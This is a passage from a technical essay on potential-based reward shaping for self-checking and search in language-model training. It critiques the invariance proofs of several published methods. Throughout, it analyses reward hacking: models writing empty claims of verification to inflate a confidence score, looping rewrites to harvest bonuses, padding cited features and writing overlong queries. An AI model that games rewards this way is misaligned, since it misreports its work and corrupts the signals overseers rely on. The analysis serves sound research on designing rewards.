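Every intermediate state with a positive potential adds to the return. If the model writes a draft, makes ten checks and submits, its discounted bonuses total 0.473 and the discounted repayment is 0.448. The net gain is about 0.026, far less than the penalty for the ten checks.

The gap grows with delay. After about 460 steps, a repayment counts for less than 1% of its nominal amount, and if each token is a step, that is only a few paragraphs. Suppose the potential is 0.9 for a draft that is right with probability 0.6. Submitting at once gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, while writing filler for long enough reduces both the outcome reward and the repayment to almost nothing, so the model does better by writing filler. With the correct shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each step spent at a potential of 0.9 reduces the reward by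 0.009. After discounting, these reductions add up to exactly what the model gains by postponing the repayment, so delay no longer helps.

*Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on predicting response length token by token, lists a matching discount and a potential that stays fixed during training among its conditions for policy invariance. The potential doesn't actually have to stay fixed. Müller and Kudenko keep improving theirs while the robots learn, relying on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that covers changing potentials. The cancellation requires the number subtracted when the learner leaves a state to equal the number added when it arrived. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after each update of the potential.

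### A "thinking reward" without repayment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* that their reward for the quality of a model's reasoning is policy-invariant. They trained a scoring model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning texts, all with right answers. In each pair, another language model picked the text with the better structure and steps. Repeated and redundant checks count against a text, so the score bears directly on self-verification.

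The score enters the training reward as

r = r_v × (1 − α + α × score),

where r_v is the outcome reward of 1 or 0, the score lies between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1.

To show that this preserves the optimal policies, Zhang and colleagues define a potential equal to the score of the text so far if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise. They add up its differences over a response. Because the intermediate values cancel and the question has a score of zero, the total is γᵀ times the score of the complete response. They add this total, weighted by α, to the outcome reward. They do not set the potential to zero at the end, which would have made the total zero and removed the thinking reward from the formula.

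Their formal proof follows the standard argument, in which shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential. For the last step to work, the finished response must have a value of minus α times its score. But no reward follows a finished response, so its value is zero, and the last step works only if every finished response has a score of zero.

The potential also has a defect that is easier to repair. It depends on whether the final answer will be right, which the text so far does not determine. Setting the potential to zero everywhere except at the finished response would fix this and give the same total, but the repayment would still be missing.

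Two policies that always answer correctly are a counterexample to the claim. Both earn 1 under the outcome reward, so both are optimal. If their reasoning scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.88, and only the first remains optimal.

This example is harmless, since the remaining policy is always right. If a policy could find a right answer to every question, the new reward would never favour a policy that sometimes gives wrong ones. This is because wrong answers earn no reward, and it doesn't depend on potentials. A real model often can't tell which answer is right, and then a gain in style can outweigh a loss in accuracy. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.882, while one that is right 95% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.855. Because a right answer always earns at least 0.8, the best policy under the new reward still reaches at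 least 80% of the best possible accuracy.

Across three models and two groups of benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points higher after training with the thinking reward than with the outcome reward alone. This supports the reward as a useful second goal, but it doesn't support the theorem. The training algorithm computes one total reward per response and compares it with the totals of other responses to the same question. With the repayment, the thinking reward would have added zero to each total, so it could not have changed the training.

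### Turning any reward into a potential

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to automatically convert any reward an adviser might suggest into a potential difference. One such reward was a point for each move right or down on their 20-by-20 grid.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on both the state and the action. Wiewiora and colleagues had introduced such potentials in 2003 and warned that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), lowers the value of each action by its own potential, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues let the learner estimate Φ during training, as the negative of the expected sum of future advice rewards. Once this estimate is accurate, the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average. They argued that the learner had to add back only Φ₀, the estimate at the start of training,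 so no correction is needed if Φ₀ is zero. On the grid, this method learned much faster than a learner without advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error and reported it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The original derivation sums the shaping rewards from the first step of learning, so its result holds only for the first action. For an action at a later time t, the same sum leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time, which is no longer zero.

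With a bonus of 0.05 per check, the learned potential of an action becomes the negative of the bonuses that the learner expects to collect from then on. Subtracting this potential raises the action's value by exactly those bonuses, so the learner has as much incentive to check as it would with the fixed bonus. Setting the final potential to zero does not help, because the dependence on actions now comes from the start of the sum. The problem was predictable because the payments are meant to equal the advice on average. If the learner expects the same reward for each action as it would under the fixed bonus, it has the same reason to change its behaviour.

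Behboudian and colleagues repeated the original grid experiment and again found faster learning. They then tried bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, rewarding moves away from the goal. The original method did not reach the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but with good advice the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner given no advice.

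Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The advice influences which action the learner picks, and its weight falls to zero over a set number of episodes. This worked with both good and bad advice, but they made the weight fall faster for bad advice, which a developer could not do without knowing the advice's quality.

### Three questions for a proposed bonus

These failures suggest three questions to ask of any bonus that is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged.

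1. **Can the program compute the potential from the text so far?** If the potential depends on the next action, on bonuses still to come or on whether the final answer will be right, the sum can favour some actions from the start.
2. **Does the potential return to zero however the episode ends?** The developer should go through every ending in the code, including the text limit, a crashed tool and an answer that the grader can't read.
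3. **Do the payments still cancel in the quantity that training maximizes?** The discounts must match, and each state must have the same potential on arrival and on departure. Later processing matters too. A program that raises negative rewards to zero, for instance, would pay every bonus and delete the repayment.

If the answer to all three is yes, the bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A no removes the general guarantee.

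The third question is the hardest to answer for current language-model training. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, sets the final potential to zero in its proposition on policy invariance. It calls the result a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee, partly because the algorithm rescales rewards within groups of responses.

The capped bonus from the previous section, 0.05 for the first check only, can be written as a difference in potential, with a potential of 0 before any check and 0.05 afterwards. However, it isn't repaid at submission, so the model keeps the 0.05. A penalty of 0.02 per check isn't repaid either, and it shouldn't be, because it accounts for the computation each check uses. Repaying it at submission would leave needless checks unpenalized.

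## Estimated correctness as the potential

The probability that the answer is correct is a more natural potential than a count of checks, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Using this probability rewards the model when its answer becomes more likely to be correct and penalizes it when the answer becomes less likely to be correct. But published methods use at least three different probabilities, and the same check can receive no reward under one and a large bonus under another.

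### Three probabilities

*Draft correctness* is the probability that the current draft is right, given the text so far. On the hard problem, it is 0.60 once the model has written its draft. A separate verifier or the model itself can estimate this probability without knowing the true answer.

*Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the true answer, even if the draft contains a different one. Computing it requires an answer key, because the training program appends the reference answer to the text and measures how likely the model was to write it.

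*Success probability* is the probability that the episode ends with a correct answer if a specified policy continues from the current text. A program can estimate it by sampling many completions from that policy and grading them. The probability depends on the policy, since one that submits immediately and one that checks first have different chances of success from the same text.

The table applies all three to the hard problem. The values for answer probability assume only two candidate answers. The values for success probability assume a policy that answers immediately but, if the text contains a fault report, gives a new answer that is right half the time.

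| | Draft correctness | Answer probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value before the check | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Average change if the check reports no fault (62%) | +0.271 | +0.201 | +0.271 |
| Average change if it reports a fault (38%) | −0.442 | +0.302 | −0.100 |
| Average change over both results | 0 | +0.240 | +0.130 |
| Change from the revision after a fault report | +0.342 | – | 0 |

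If the program subtracts the last potential at submission, none of these potentials affects which policy is best. They differ in which step receives the reward during training, and in what extra reward remains if the program omits that subtraction.

### A calibrated check earns nothing on average

An estimator is calibrated if, among the drafts to which it gives 0.6, 60% are right. Suppose that Φ(s) is the true probability that the draft is right given the text s, and let X be 1 if the draft is right and 0 if not. A check adds a result z to the text and leaves the draft alone, so X is the same before and after. The average potential after the check is then

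Σ P(z | s) Φ(s, z) = Σ P(z | s) P(X = 1 | s, z) = Σ P(X = 1, z | s) = P(X = 1 | s) = Φ(s),

where each sum runs over the possible results z. The average change is zero.

On the hard problem, the reward for the check is 0.271 with probability 0.62 and -0.442 with probability 0.38. Both products have magnitude 0.168, so the average reward is zero. On the easy problem, the reward is 0.015 with probability 0.886 and -0.120 with probability 0.114, which also averages to zero. A more accurate check produces larger changes but the same average. A performative check produces no evidence, so a calibrated estimate does not change and the reward is exactly zero.

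The benefit of checking appears one step later, when the revision after a fault report raises draft correctness from 0.158 to 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.342. This revision follows 38% of checks, so the average reward is 0.13 per check, which equals the rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.73.

An estimator can be calibrated over the whole training set and still give checks a nonzero average reward on some kinds of problem. Suppose it estimates a 0.5 chance of correctness for drafts on hard problems when 60% of them are right, and the check's result corrects this error. Checks on hard problems then receive an average reward of 0.1, while checks on problems where the initial estimate is too high receive a negative average reward.

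A calibrated estimator also makes it much less harmful to omit the final subtraction of the potential at submission. The leftover term is the draft's estimated correctness at submission, which on average equals the model's accuracy. The omission therefore counts the outcome reward twice, which changes the best policy only by halving the weight of the checking and revising penalties relative to a right answer. In the running example, a check is worthwhile when the draft's probability of being right is below about 0.86, instead of about 0.82. With the check-counting potential, the same omission made endless checking optimal. But the benefit lasts only while the estimator stays calibrated, and training without the subtraction rewards the model for finding text that the estimator overrates.

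### Evidence raises the probability of the true answer

Answer probability behaves differently because the program that computes it already knows the truth. Suppose that the model gives 0.6 to the answer in its draft and 0.4 to the only alternative, and that these beliefs are calibrated. Before the check, the true answer has an average probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the check reports no fault, the beliefs become 0.871 and 0.129. If it reports one, they become 0.158 and 0.842. The average probability of the true answer is now

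0.62 × (0.871² + 0.129²) + 0.38 × (0.158² + 0.842²) = 0.76.

The average reward for the check is 0.24. The average is positive whether or not the check reports a fault, since a fault report usually moves belief from a wrong draft to the right alternative.

The general argument uses the squares in these sums. If a calibrated model gives an answer probability b, that answer is correct with probability b, so it contributes b² to the average. Evidence moves b up or down but leaves its mean unchanged, so the mean of b² becomes larger than the square of the mean. The average gain is the variance of b summed over the candidate answers, which is never negative.

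Most methods use the logarithm of the answer probability. The average gain is then the mutual information between the check's result and the true answer, which is also never negative. (The average log-probability is minus the entropy of the model's beliefs, which the next section considers as a potential.) With natural logarithms, the gain is 0.27 on the hard problem and 0.026 on the easy one. The gain on the easy problem slightly exceeds the 0.02 penalty for a check, so unless this bonus is subtracted later, it would make a needless check just worth making.

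### Success probability and the advantage of a step

Let V(s) be the probability of success if a policy μ continues from s. When the only reward is a grade at the end and γ is 1, the average of V after an action, minus V before it, is the action's *advantage* under μ, which measures how much better the action is than leaving the choice to μ. If V is the potential, the average potential difference for a step therefore equals its advantage.

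The average reward for a check therefore depends on what μ would have done. If μ always checks, and revises after a fault report, its probability of success on the hard problem is 0.73 before it starts. The average reward for the check is then zero because V already includes the check's benefit. Submitting without a check lowers the probability of success from 0.73 to 0.60.

If μ would have answered at once, the check gets the credit, because the forced answer can use the check's result and its accuracy rises by 0.13. On the easy problem, a policy that sensibly ignores fault reports gains nothing from the check, while one that revises after every fault report loses 0.041. This version of the potential comes closest to what a developer wants from a checking bonus, because the reward for the check equals the accuracy the model would gain from it if it had to answer immediately.

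### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They split a model's reasoning into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After a block, they tell the model that its time is up and it must give its best answer. They use the share of correct answers to estimate the probability of success at that point, and they call the change in probability from one block to the next "progress".

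The method has two versions. The first samples 20 forced answers at each cut-off point, keeps the reasoning that made the most progress and led to a right answer, and trains the model to imitate it. The second uses reinforcement learning. It cuts the reasoning after a random number of blocks, then has half of the new attempts answer immediately and the other half continue reasoning. Comparing the two halves gives an estimate of what further reasoning is worth.

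Such estimates are noisy. If a check raises the success probability from 0.60 to 0.73 and we estimate each probability from 20 samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, which is larger than the effect of 0.13. One estimate therefore gives little information about a particular check, so the method depends on averaging over many problems.

The formula has no term that cancels the accumulated bonus. Over a whole response, progress adds up to the success probability after the last block minus the probability before the first, so the total bonus is close to a second copy of the outcome reward. The method also differs from ordinary shaping by taking the text before each block from an earlier version of the model, so the bonus credits a block with its own progress but not with the later progress it makes possible. Under this rule, a potential based on the draft's correctness would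 give a check no credit on average, whereas a forced answer can use the check's result immediately. Qu and colleagues say the best choice of μ remains an open question.

They justify the bonus by *cumulative regret*, the sum over all blocks of the gap between the best achievable success probability and that of the forced answer. A policy that reaches the right answer early has less regret than one that reaches it late. Reducing regret is a different goal from maximizing the final grade alone, and they do not argue that the bonus preserves the optimal policies.

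The gains in accuracy were small. DeepScaleR-1.5B initially averaged 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, and reached 55.0% after training with the outcome reward alone and 55.9% after training with the bonus. A length penalty lowered the score to 50.8%. A second small model started at 44.9% and reached 46.0% without the bonus and 47.1% with it. The saving in text was clearer, with the bonus-trained model needing 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than the outcome-trained one for the same accuracy.

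### TIPS

In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use answer probability as an explicit potential and say that it preserves the optimal policy. They train search agents, models that answer factual questions by querying a collection of Wikipedia passages up to four times. A turn consists of some reasoning, a query and the passages that come back. The potential is

Φ(S) = log Σ p(A | S),

where S is the text so far and the sum runs over the accepted answers A. The probabilities come from the *teacher*, a frozen copy of the model that the training program replaces with a newer copy every 200 steps. Each turn earns α[Φ(after) − Φ(before)], where α sets the scale.

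They compared this with PPO, a standard algorithm that here received only the outcome reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one, averaged over seven benchmarks, rose from 37.3% with PPO to 41.7% with their method. Accuracy improved most on questions that need several facts, such as those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it rose from 32.9% to 43.0%. On Natural Questions, where one search is often enough, the gain was 1.4 points. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 30.2% to 33.6% on average. Scoring by the teacher increased computation by about 12%.

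Park, Cho and Lee (2026) got a less favourable result when they ran TIPS as a baseline in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, TIPS reached 38.2%, against 39.6% for Search-R1, which uses only the outcome reward. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was wider, at 40.9% against 45.6%. The advantage of TIPS over outcome-only training may therefore depend on how well the developer has tuned the latter.

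The proof of invariance in *TIPS* correctly sets the potential of the final state to zero. The appendix wrongly adds that one can always arrange this "by subtracting a constant from Φ". If one episode ends with a log-probability of −0.2 and another with −3, no single constant brings both to zero, and any constant cancels out of the differences anyway. The program has to subtract each episode's own final potential from the reward at the end of that episode.

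The pseudocode in the appendix has no such step. It records the potential after the question and after each segment of text, then takes successive differences. It is meant to explain how much computation the method needs, and it averages over the accepted answers where the formula adds their probabilities, so the actual training code may differ. If training followed the pseudocode, the total bonuses of the two episodes above would differ by 2.8α. With α = 0.1, that is 0.28, more than a quarter of the reward for a right answer.

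A bonus of this kind that is not later subtracted should favour extra searches, since evidence raises the potential on average. The reported response lengths don't show whether it did. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,607 tokens with TIPS and 810 with PPO, but the smaller model averaged 552 with TIPS and 1,367 with PPO.

Xie and colleagues also adjusted the scale α during training to keep the average size of the bonus per turn within a chosen range. The table gives the change in exact-match score relative to PPO.

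| Average bonus per turn | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.05 | +1.4% | 0% (training crashed) | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | +7.3% | +11.9% | +11.4% |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | −3.4% | +3.1% | 0% |

Invariant shaping leaves the best policy the same at every scale, but a large α can still hurt, possibly by adding noise. With the repayment, the shaping lowers the return from each turn onward by α times the value of Φ at the start of that turn. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and reinforces actions that do better than predicted. The critic can't fully predict the shift because Φ depends on the reference answer, which isn't among the critic's inputs. A moderate shift can cancel some of the luck in the outcome, much as a baseline does (a later section returns to this), but a large one adds more noise than it removes.

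The other explanation is that the program did not deduct the shaping reward in practice. Then α is the weight of a second goal, and setting it too high draws the model away from the first. Xie and colleagues write that a large shaping term can compete with the final reward, which cannot happen at the optimum if the program deducts that term. The table fits both explanations. Repeating the experiment with an explicit deduction at submission would distinguish them.

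Using another model as the teacher instead of the frozen copy hurt performance more than a bad scale did. With Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 29.0%, below PPO's 37.3%. A smaller TIPS-trained teacher gave 30.0%, even though it was the strongest model Xie and colleagues had. They conclude that a teacher needs to behave like the model in training more than it needs to be good. If the added rewards were exactly offset by the end of each episode, even an ill-suited teacher would not change the best policy, but it could still push a 500-step training run in the wrong direction.

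Another variant gave a turn a bonus only if it raised the potential above its previous highest value, and never penalized a turn, to avoid discouraging exploration. Accuracy fell to 35.2%, below that of PPO. Xie and colleagues suspect that this rule discards useful information about harmful turns.

They also argue that this variant preserves the optimal policy, because its leftover term depends only on the highest potential before the current turn and at the end. But the highest potential at the end depends on what the model does, so the leftover term is a second goal. This can go wrong on the hard problem when draft correctness is the potential. A check would earn 0.271 when it reports no fault and lose nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.168. The revision after a fault report would earn nothing, because 0.5 is still below the starting value of 0.60, even though such repairs are what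 make checks worthwhile.

### Similar gains without a repayment

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), rewards search agents for almost the same quantity. It uses the log-probability of the reference answer divided by the answer's length, computed by the model in training instead of a separate teacher. Every turn except the last receives the change in this value as its reward. The last turn receives only the outcome reward, so the formula appears not to subtract the earlier gains at the end.

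An ablation supports this reading. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO averaged 60.2 on seven benchmarks, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. It averaged 51.9 when trained with only the outcome reward and 53.5 with only the gains. If the potential had been set to zero at the end of each attempt, the gains would have added the same total to every attempt at a question, and training on them alone would have had no goal. The gains must therefore have acted as a goal themselves, and evidently a good one, since a model that is more confident of the true answer usually answers better.

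IGPO also rescales each gain by subtracting the average gain over all attempts at the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.5, a search that gains 0.1 receives −0.4. Subtracting the average acts as a penalty on each turn and may discourage searches that add little. It also makes the total depend on the number of turns, so a term added before the rescaling to cancel the gains would no longer cancel them exactly. In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that the size of such sums changes with the number of turns. Their version compares each gain only with gains at the same turn in other attempts and divides the sum by the square root of the number of terms. The last turn still receives only the outcome reward.

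*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the gain by comparing the answer probability after a search with what it would have been if the search had returned random documents from other questions. This isn't a difference between successive states, so the gains don't telescope, and the method doesn't subtract them later.

Two of Liang and colleagues' examples closely resemble self-checking. When asked for the capital of France, the model wrote that it was Paris, added "Let me verify", and searched. This needless check received a reward of 0.13. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model made a sensible search but lost 0.24. The documents also mentioned 1887, when construction began, which made the model slightly less sure of the correct answer, 1889. Liang and colleagues now ignore all gains and losses smaller than 0.5.

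They also count only a tenth of each loss, because at full strength the losses taught the model to stop searching, and average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.1%. For draft correctness, the same rule would raise the average for a check on the hard problem from zero to 0.151. At first they also gave the bonus to every word of a query, and the model wrote needlessly long queries to collect more of it. They now divide the bonus by the query's length.

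### From searching to self-checking

TIPS, IGPO and related methods train search agents, so they bear on self-checking only by analogy. A search gives the model text it did not have, whereas rereading or recalculating adds no outside facts, though it can still change the model's beliefs by doing work that the draft skipped. Running a program falls somewhere in between. In mathematics, much of the rise in answer probability would probably occur when the model first wrote the right number, in the draft or in a revision, leaving little for the check. The evidence from meta reinforcement fine-tuning is more relevant because it comes from mathematical reasoning, but the method's blocks mix checks with new attempts.

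### When the estimate is wrong

If an estimate differs from the true draft correctness by some error, the average payment for a check is

(average error after the check) − (error before it).

A constant bias therefore cancels, but an error introduced by the check does not. Suppose an estimator gives 0.95 instead of the correct 0.871 to every draft that passes a check on the hard problem, and is otherwise accurate. The reward for checking is then 0.350 with probability 0.62 and −0.442 with probability 0.38. The average is 0.049, so this moderate overconfidence has almost the same effect as the fixed bonus of 0.05.

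The model can also cause the error. If the potential is the model's stated confidence, the model can write "I have verified this carefully" and raise the number from 0.60 to 0.90 without testing anything. It then receives a reward of 0.30, more than three times the 0.091 it would receive for a real check on the hard problem.

Answer probability is harder to inflate, because confidence in a wrong draft takes probability away from the true answer. How much harder depends on whether the reward uses the probability or its logarithm. Suppose that empty assurances raise the model's belief in its draft from 0.6 to 0.9. The average probability of the true answer rises from 0.52 to 0.58, so the assurances increase the reward. The average logarithm falls by 0.31, because confident mistakes lower it sharply. Unless the gain is later subtracted, plain probability rewards exaggeration, while the logarithm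 rewards beliefs that match the evidence. Wang and colleagues found the logarithm slightly better, 60.2 against 59.4, and attribute this to numerical stability. *A²TGPO* uses the plain probability.

A success probability estimated from graded answers is the hardest estimate for the model to inflate by claiming to be right. Such claims raise it only if they change the answer the model gives when its time is up.

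The repayment neutralises every error that depends only on the text. The table lists the main cases.

| Error | Without a repayment | With a repayment |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is too high after every passed check | Each check on the hard problem earns 0.049 on average | The total is unaffected |
| Empty assurances raise the estimate from 0.60 to 0.90 | The model keeps 0.30 | The model loses 0.30 at submission and still bears the cost of the text |
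| The program samples a new estimate of the same state on arrival and on departure | Random errors enter the total | They remain, but average to zero if the estimates are unbiased |
| The estimator changes between arrival and departure | The difference enters the total | The difference remains |
| The answer key is wrong or incomplete | The bonus and the grade are both wrong | The bonus cancels, but the grade is still wrong |

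The last case occurs in practice. One training question for IGPO was who wrote *Childhood*, and the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The model found Nathalie Sarraute's book of that title, answered with her name, and lost 0.81 for the search. Giving back the 0.81 would have cancelled that penalty, but the answer would still have scored zero. Wang and colleagues identify such ambiguous questions as the main reason IGPO did worse than outcome-only training on 3.6% of test questions.

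When the potential is the model's self-reported confidence, later subtracting the bonus removes the reward for exaggeration but doesn't reward accuracy. The model's reports can therefore drift until they no longer indicate which drafts need checking. The best policy would stay the same, but the bonus would no longer help the model find it. A developer who wants to use these reports has to score them separately against the graded answers, for instance with a logarithmic scoring rule.

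## Verified-so-far status and reduced uncertainty as potentials

Estimating correctness usually requires an answer key, a second model or many samples. Recording whether the model has checked its current draft is easier. This record depends only on the text so far, so it can serve as a potential.

Suppose a checked draft has potential v and an unchecked draft has potential 0, where v is now an amount the developer chooses. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are as follows.

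| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of the current draft | 0 | v | +v |
| Another check of the same draft | v | v | 0 |
| Revision of a checked draft | v | 0 | −v |
| Revision of an unchecked draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Submission of a checked draft | v | 0 | −v |
| Submission of an unchecked draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that checks its draft and then submits it receives +v for the check and −v on submission. If it checks, revises, checks the new draft and submits, it receives +v, −v, +v and −v. These rewards add up to zero over every complete episode. Unlike a count of checks, this potential does not rise when the model checks the same draft again, and it returns to zero when the model revises the draft, because the earlier check tested a different answer.

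### A bonus for submitting a checked answer

If the program leaves out the potential difference at submission, the total bonus is v when the model has checked the draft it submits and 0 otherwise. On the easy problem, this works like the earlier cap of one rewarded check. The bonus is bounded, but with v = 0.05 the best policy still makes one needless check.

Unlike the cap, it also affects revisions. Suppose the model may check again after revising on the hard problem but may not revise twice. Checking the revised draft can't change what the model does next, but it still earns a net 0.03. Revising also becomes slightly less attractive, because the model gives up 0.05 and must lose another 0.02 checking again to get it back. After a fault report, revising is worthwhile only if the probability that the old draft is right is below 0.43, instead of 0.45.

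Some developers may want this bonus. If a user relies on the record of the check, a checked answer is worth more than an unchecked one, and the bonus belongs in the task reward. Bonuses without a guarantee can also help agents learn. Wang and colleagues, who gave the earlier warning about one-time bonuses, had a language model write rewards for grid worlds. These rewards were not potential differences, and they used a memory that allowed one-time bonuses for milestones. After rounds of correction, the success rate at fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without added rewards.

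### Edits that reset the status

A developer might write the rule as "add 0.05 for the first check of each new draft" and forget to subtract 0.05 when the model revises a checked draft. The model can then write "x = 4", check it, rewrite it as "4 = x" and check it again. With a penalty of 0.02 for each check and 0.005 for each rewrite, every round gains 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.025, so the model can collect reward by looping, like the bicycle riding in circles. With the subtraction included, each round loses 0.025.

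The safer implementation stores the status in one place, computes the potential before and after every step, and gives the difference as the reward. A badly chosen status can place rewards at the wrong steps, but a loop that returns to the same status cannot produce a net gain in reward.

The program still needs a rule for when two drafts count as the same. For short answers, it can use the grader's equality test, so that "4 = x" keeps the verified status of "x = 4". If the rule also keeps that status after a real change, a model could check a simple placeholder, replace it with its actual answer and submit that answer as checked. The model gains no extra reward from this because the bonus for checking is later taken back, but the record no longer shows which answers it tested.

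### Counting the share of claims checked

A long solution may contain many claims, so a developer might set the potential to v times the share of claims the model has checked. This works badly if the model decides how to divide the solution into claims.

If a solution has three routine claims and one doubtful step, checking the routine claims gives a potential of 0.75v. If the model splits the same routine material into 27 small claims and checks them all, the potential rises to 27/28 of v, about 0.96v, although the doubtful step remains untested. The model can also get the full v by writing the whole solution as a single claim and checking it superficially. Once the model has checked everything, adding another doubtful step lowers the potential, so the rule discourages the model from showing such steps.

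An experiment on explanations shows how readily models exploit a measure of this kind. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why an access rule allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, and a program can compute which ones the decision depends on. One flawed reward measured only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, so adding irrelevant ones did not lower the reward. The model learned to cite extra features, in one case eight where three settled the decision. On new cases the flawed reward reached 0.940, while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the exact reward to 0.871 on average.

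A second flawed reward measured the share of deciding features that the model cited, again without a penalty for irrelevant ones. It ended at 0.974, while the true value was 0.692. The padding did not make the explanations longer, so a length penalty would probably not have prevented it. The model received both rewards in full, with nothing subtracted later. The padding also appeared in a second implementation, but the loss was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of 0.218, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why.

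They recommend a precision term, which lowers the reward for irrelevant citations. Similarly, for claims in a solution, a separate program, rather than the model, could divide the solution by a fixed rule and weight each claim by how much the final answer depends on it.

### What should set the status?

The simplest rule sets the verified status when the model writes something like "let me verify". A stricter rule sets it only when the program can detect a test running, such as a tool call. A third rule requires the model to state whether its answer is correct and sets the status if that verdict agrees with the grader's. *LaSeR* (2025) defines a reward of this kind, which is 1 if the model's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

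The table compares them when v = 0.05 and the program does not take the bonus back at submission. It shows the bonus minus the length penalty, excluding any improvement in the answer. "Words only" means the model writes that it has checked the draft and found it right, without testing anything, in a quarter of the length of a real check.

| What sets the status | Easy problem, real check | Easy problem, words only | Hard problem, real check | Hard problem, words only |
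|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-like wording | +0.030 | +0.045 | +0.030 | +0.045 |
| A test that ran | +0.030 | −0.005 | +0.030 | −0.005 |
| A verdict that matches the grader | +0.025 | +0.044 | +0.023 | +0.025 |

The last row is surprising because agreement with the grader looks like the strictest rule. On the easy problem, a model that always writes "right" agrees with the grader 98% of the time, while one that runs the check and reports its result agrees only 90% of the time because of the false alarms. On the hard problem, running the check raises agreement from 60% to 86%, but this adds only 0.013 to the reward, and the check subtracts 0.015 more than writing "right" does. The model would still run the check there because it leads to better answers.

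Balanced training data reduces this problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) collects a model's own answers, balances and filters them, and trains the model to judge them as a separate task. If half the answers are wrong, always writing "right" is correct only half the time, while a check with the example's error rates is correct 85% of the time. Training on verification alone also improved the model's answers. A developer can't balance the data this way within an ordinary episode, because the model writes the drafts.

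Requiring a real test prevents claims of verification without a test, but it doesn't prevent empty tests, such as the comment-only code in *DeepEyesV2*. One remedy is to run the same test on a deliberately wrong answer and set the status only if the test rejects that answer. This works for code and for substituting a number into an equation, but not for rereading an argument, because then the program has nothing to run.

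### Tests that accept wrong answers

Even a genuine test can accept wrong drafts, and training can then make the model less accurate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If p is the probability that it accepts an answer and q is the share of wrong answers among those it accepts, the model is right with probability p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The reward goes up, but the share of right answers falls from 54% to 48%.

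Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the training logs alone whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the model learns the same things and the logs have the same distribution. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, and no correction based only on these logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. A correction with that guarantee becomes possible if the developer also knows whether some of the accepted answers are truly correct, information they call audits. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall.

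When the potential is a verified-so-far status, a high rate of passed checks is not evidence that the checks work. Because the bonus for reaching that status is later subtracted, a flawed test doesn't change the best policy if it only sets the status. If the test also grades the submitted answer, subtracting the bonus doesn't correct the grading errors, just as it wouldn't correct a wrong answer key.

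Arunkumar and colleagues suggest auditing rewards before training. They prepared texts of known quality and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two texts higher. The reward for sufficient citations did so 21% of the time, and a reward based only on the decision was no better than chance. A language model acting as judge was wrong 9% of the time and tended to score too low, but training with it worked as well as training with the exact reward. Rewards that scored too high did more damage than equally inaccurate ones that scored too low. A developer could test a checked status in the same way, using examples of real, empty and repeated checks.

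### When it is uncertain whether a check took place

A detector of real checks will make mistakes, so the program may have only a probability that the model has checked the draft. Parac, Nodari and colleagues deal with a similar uncertainty in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). Their agents work through tasks with several stages, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and unreliable sensors report whether each event has occurred. The potential rises with progress through the stages. When the stage is uncertain, the method averages the potential over the possible stages, weighted by probability.

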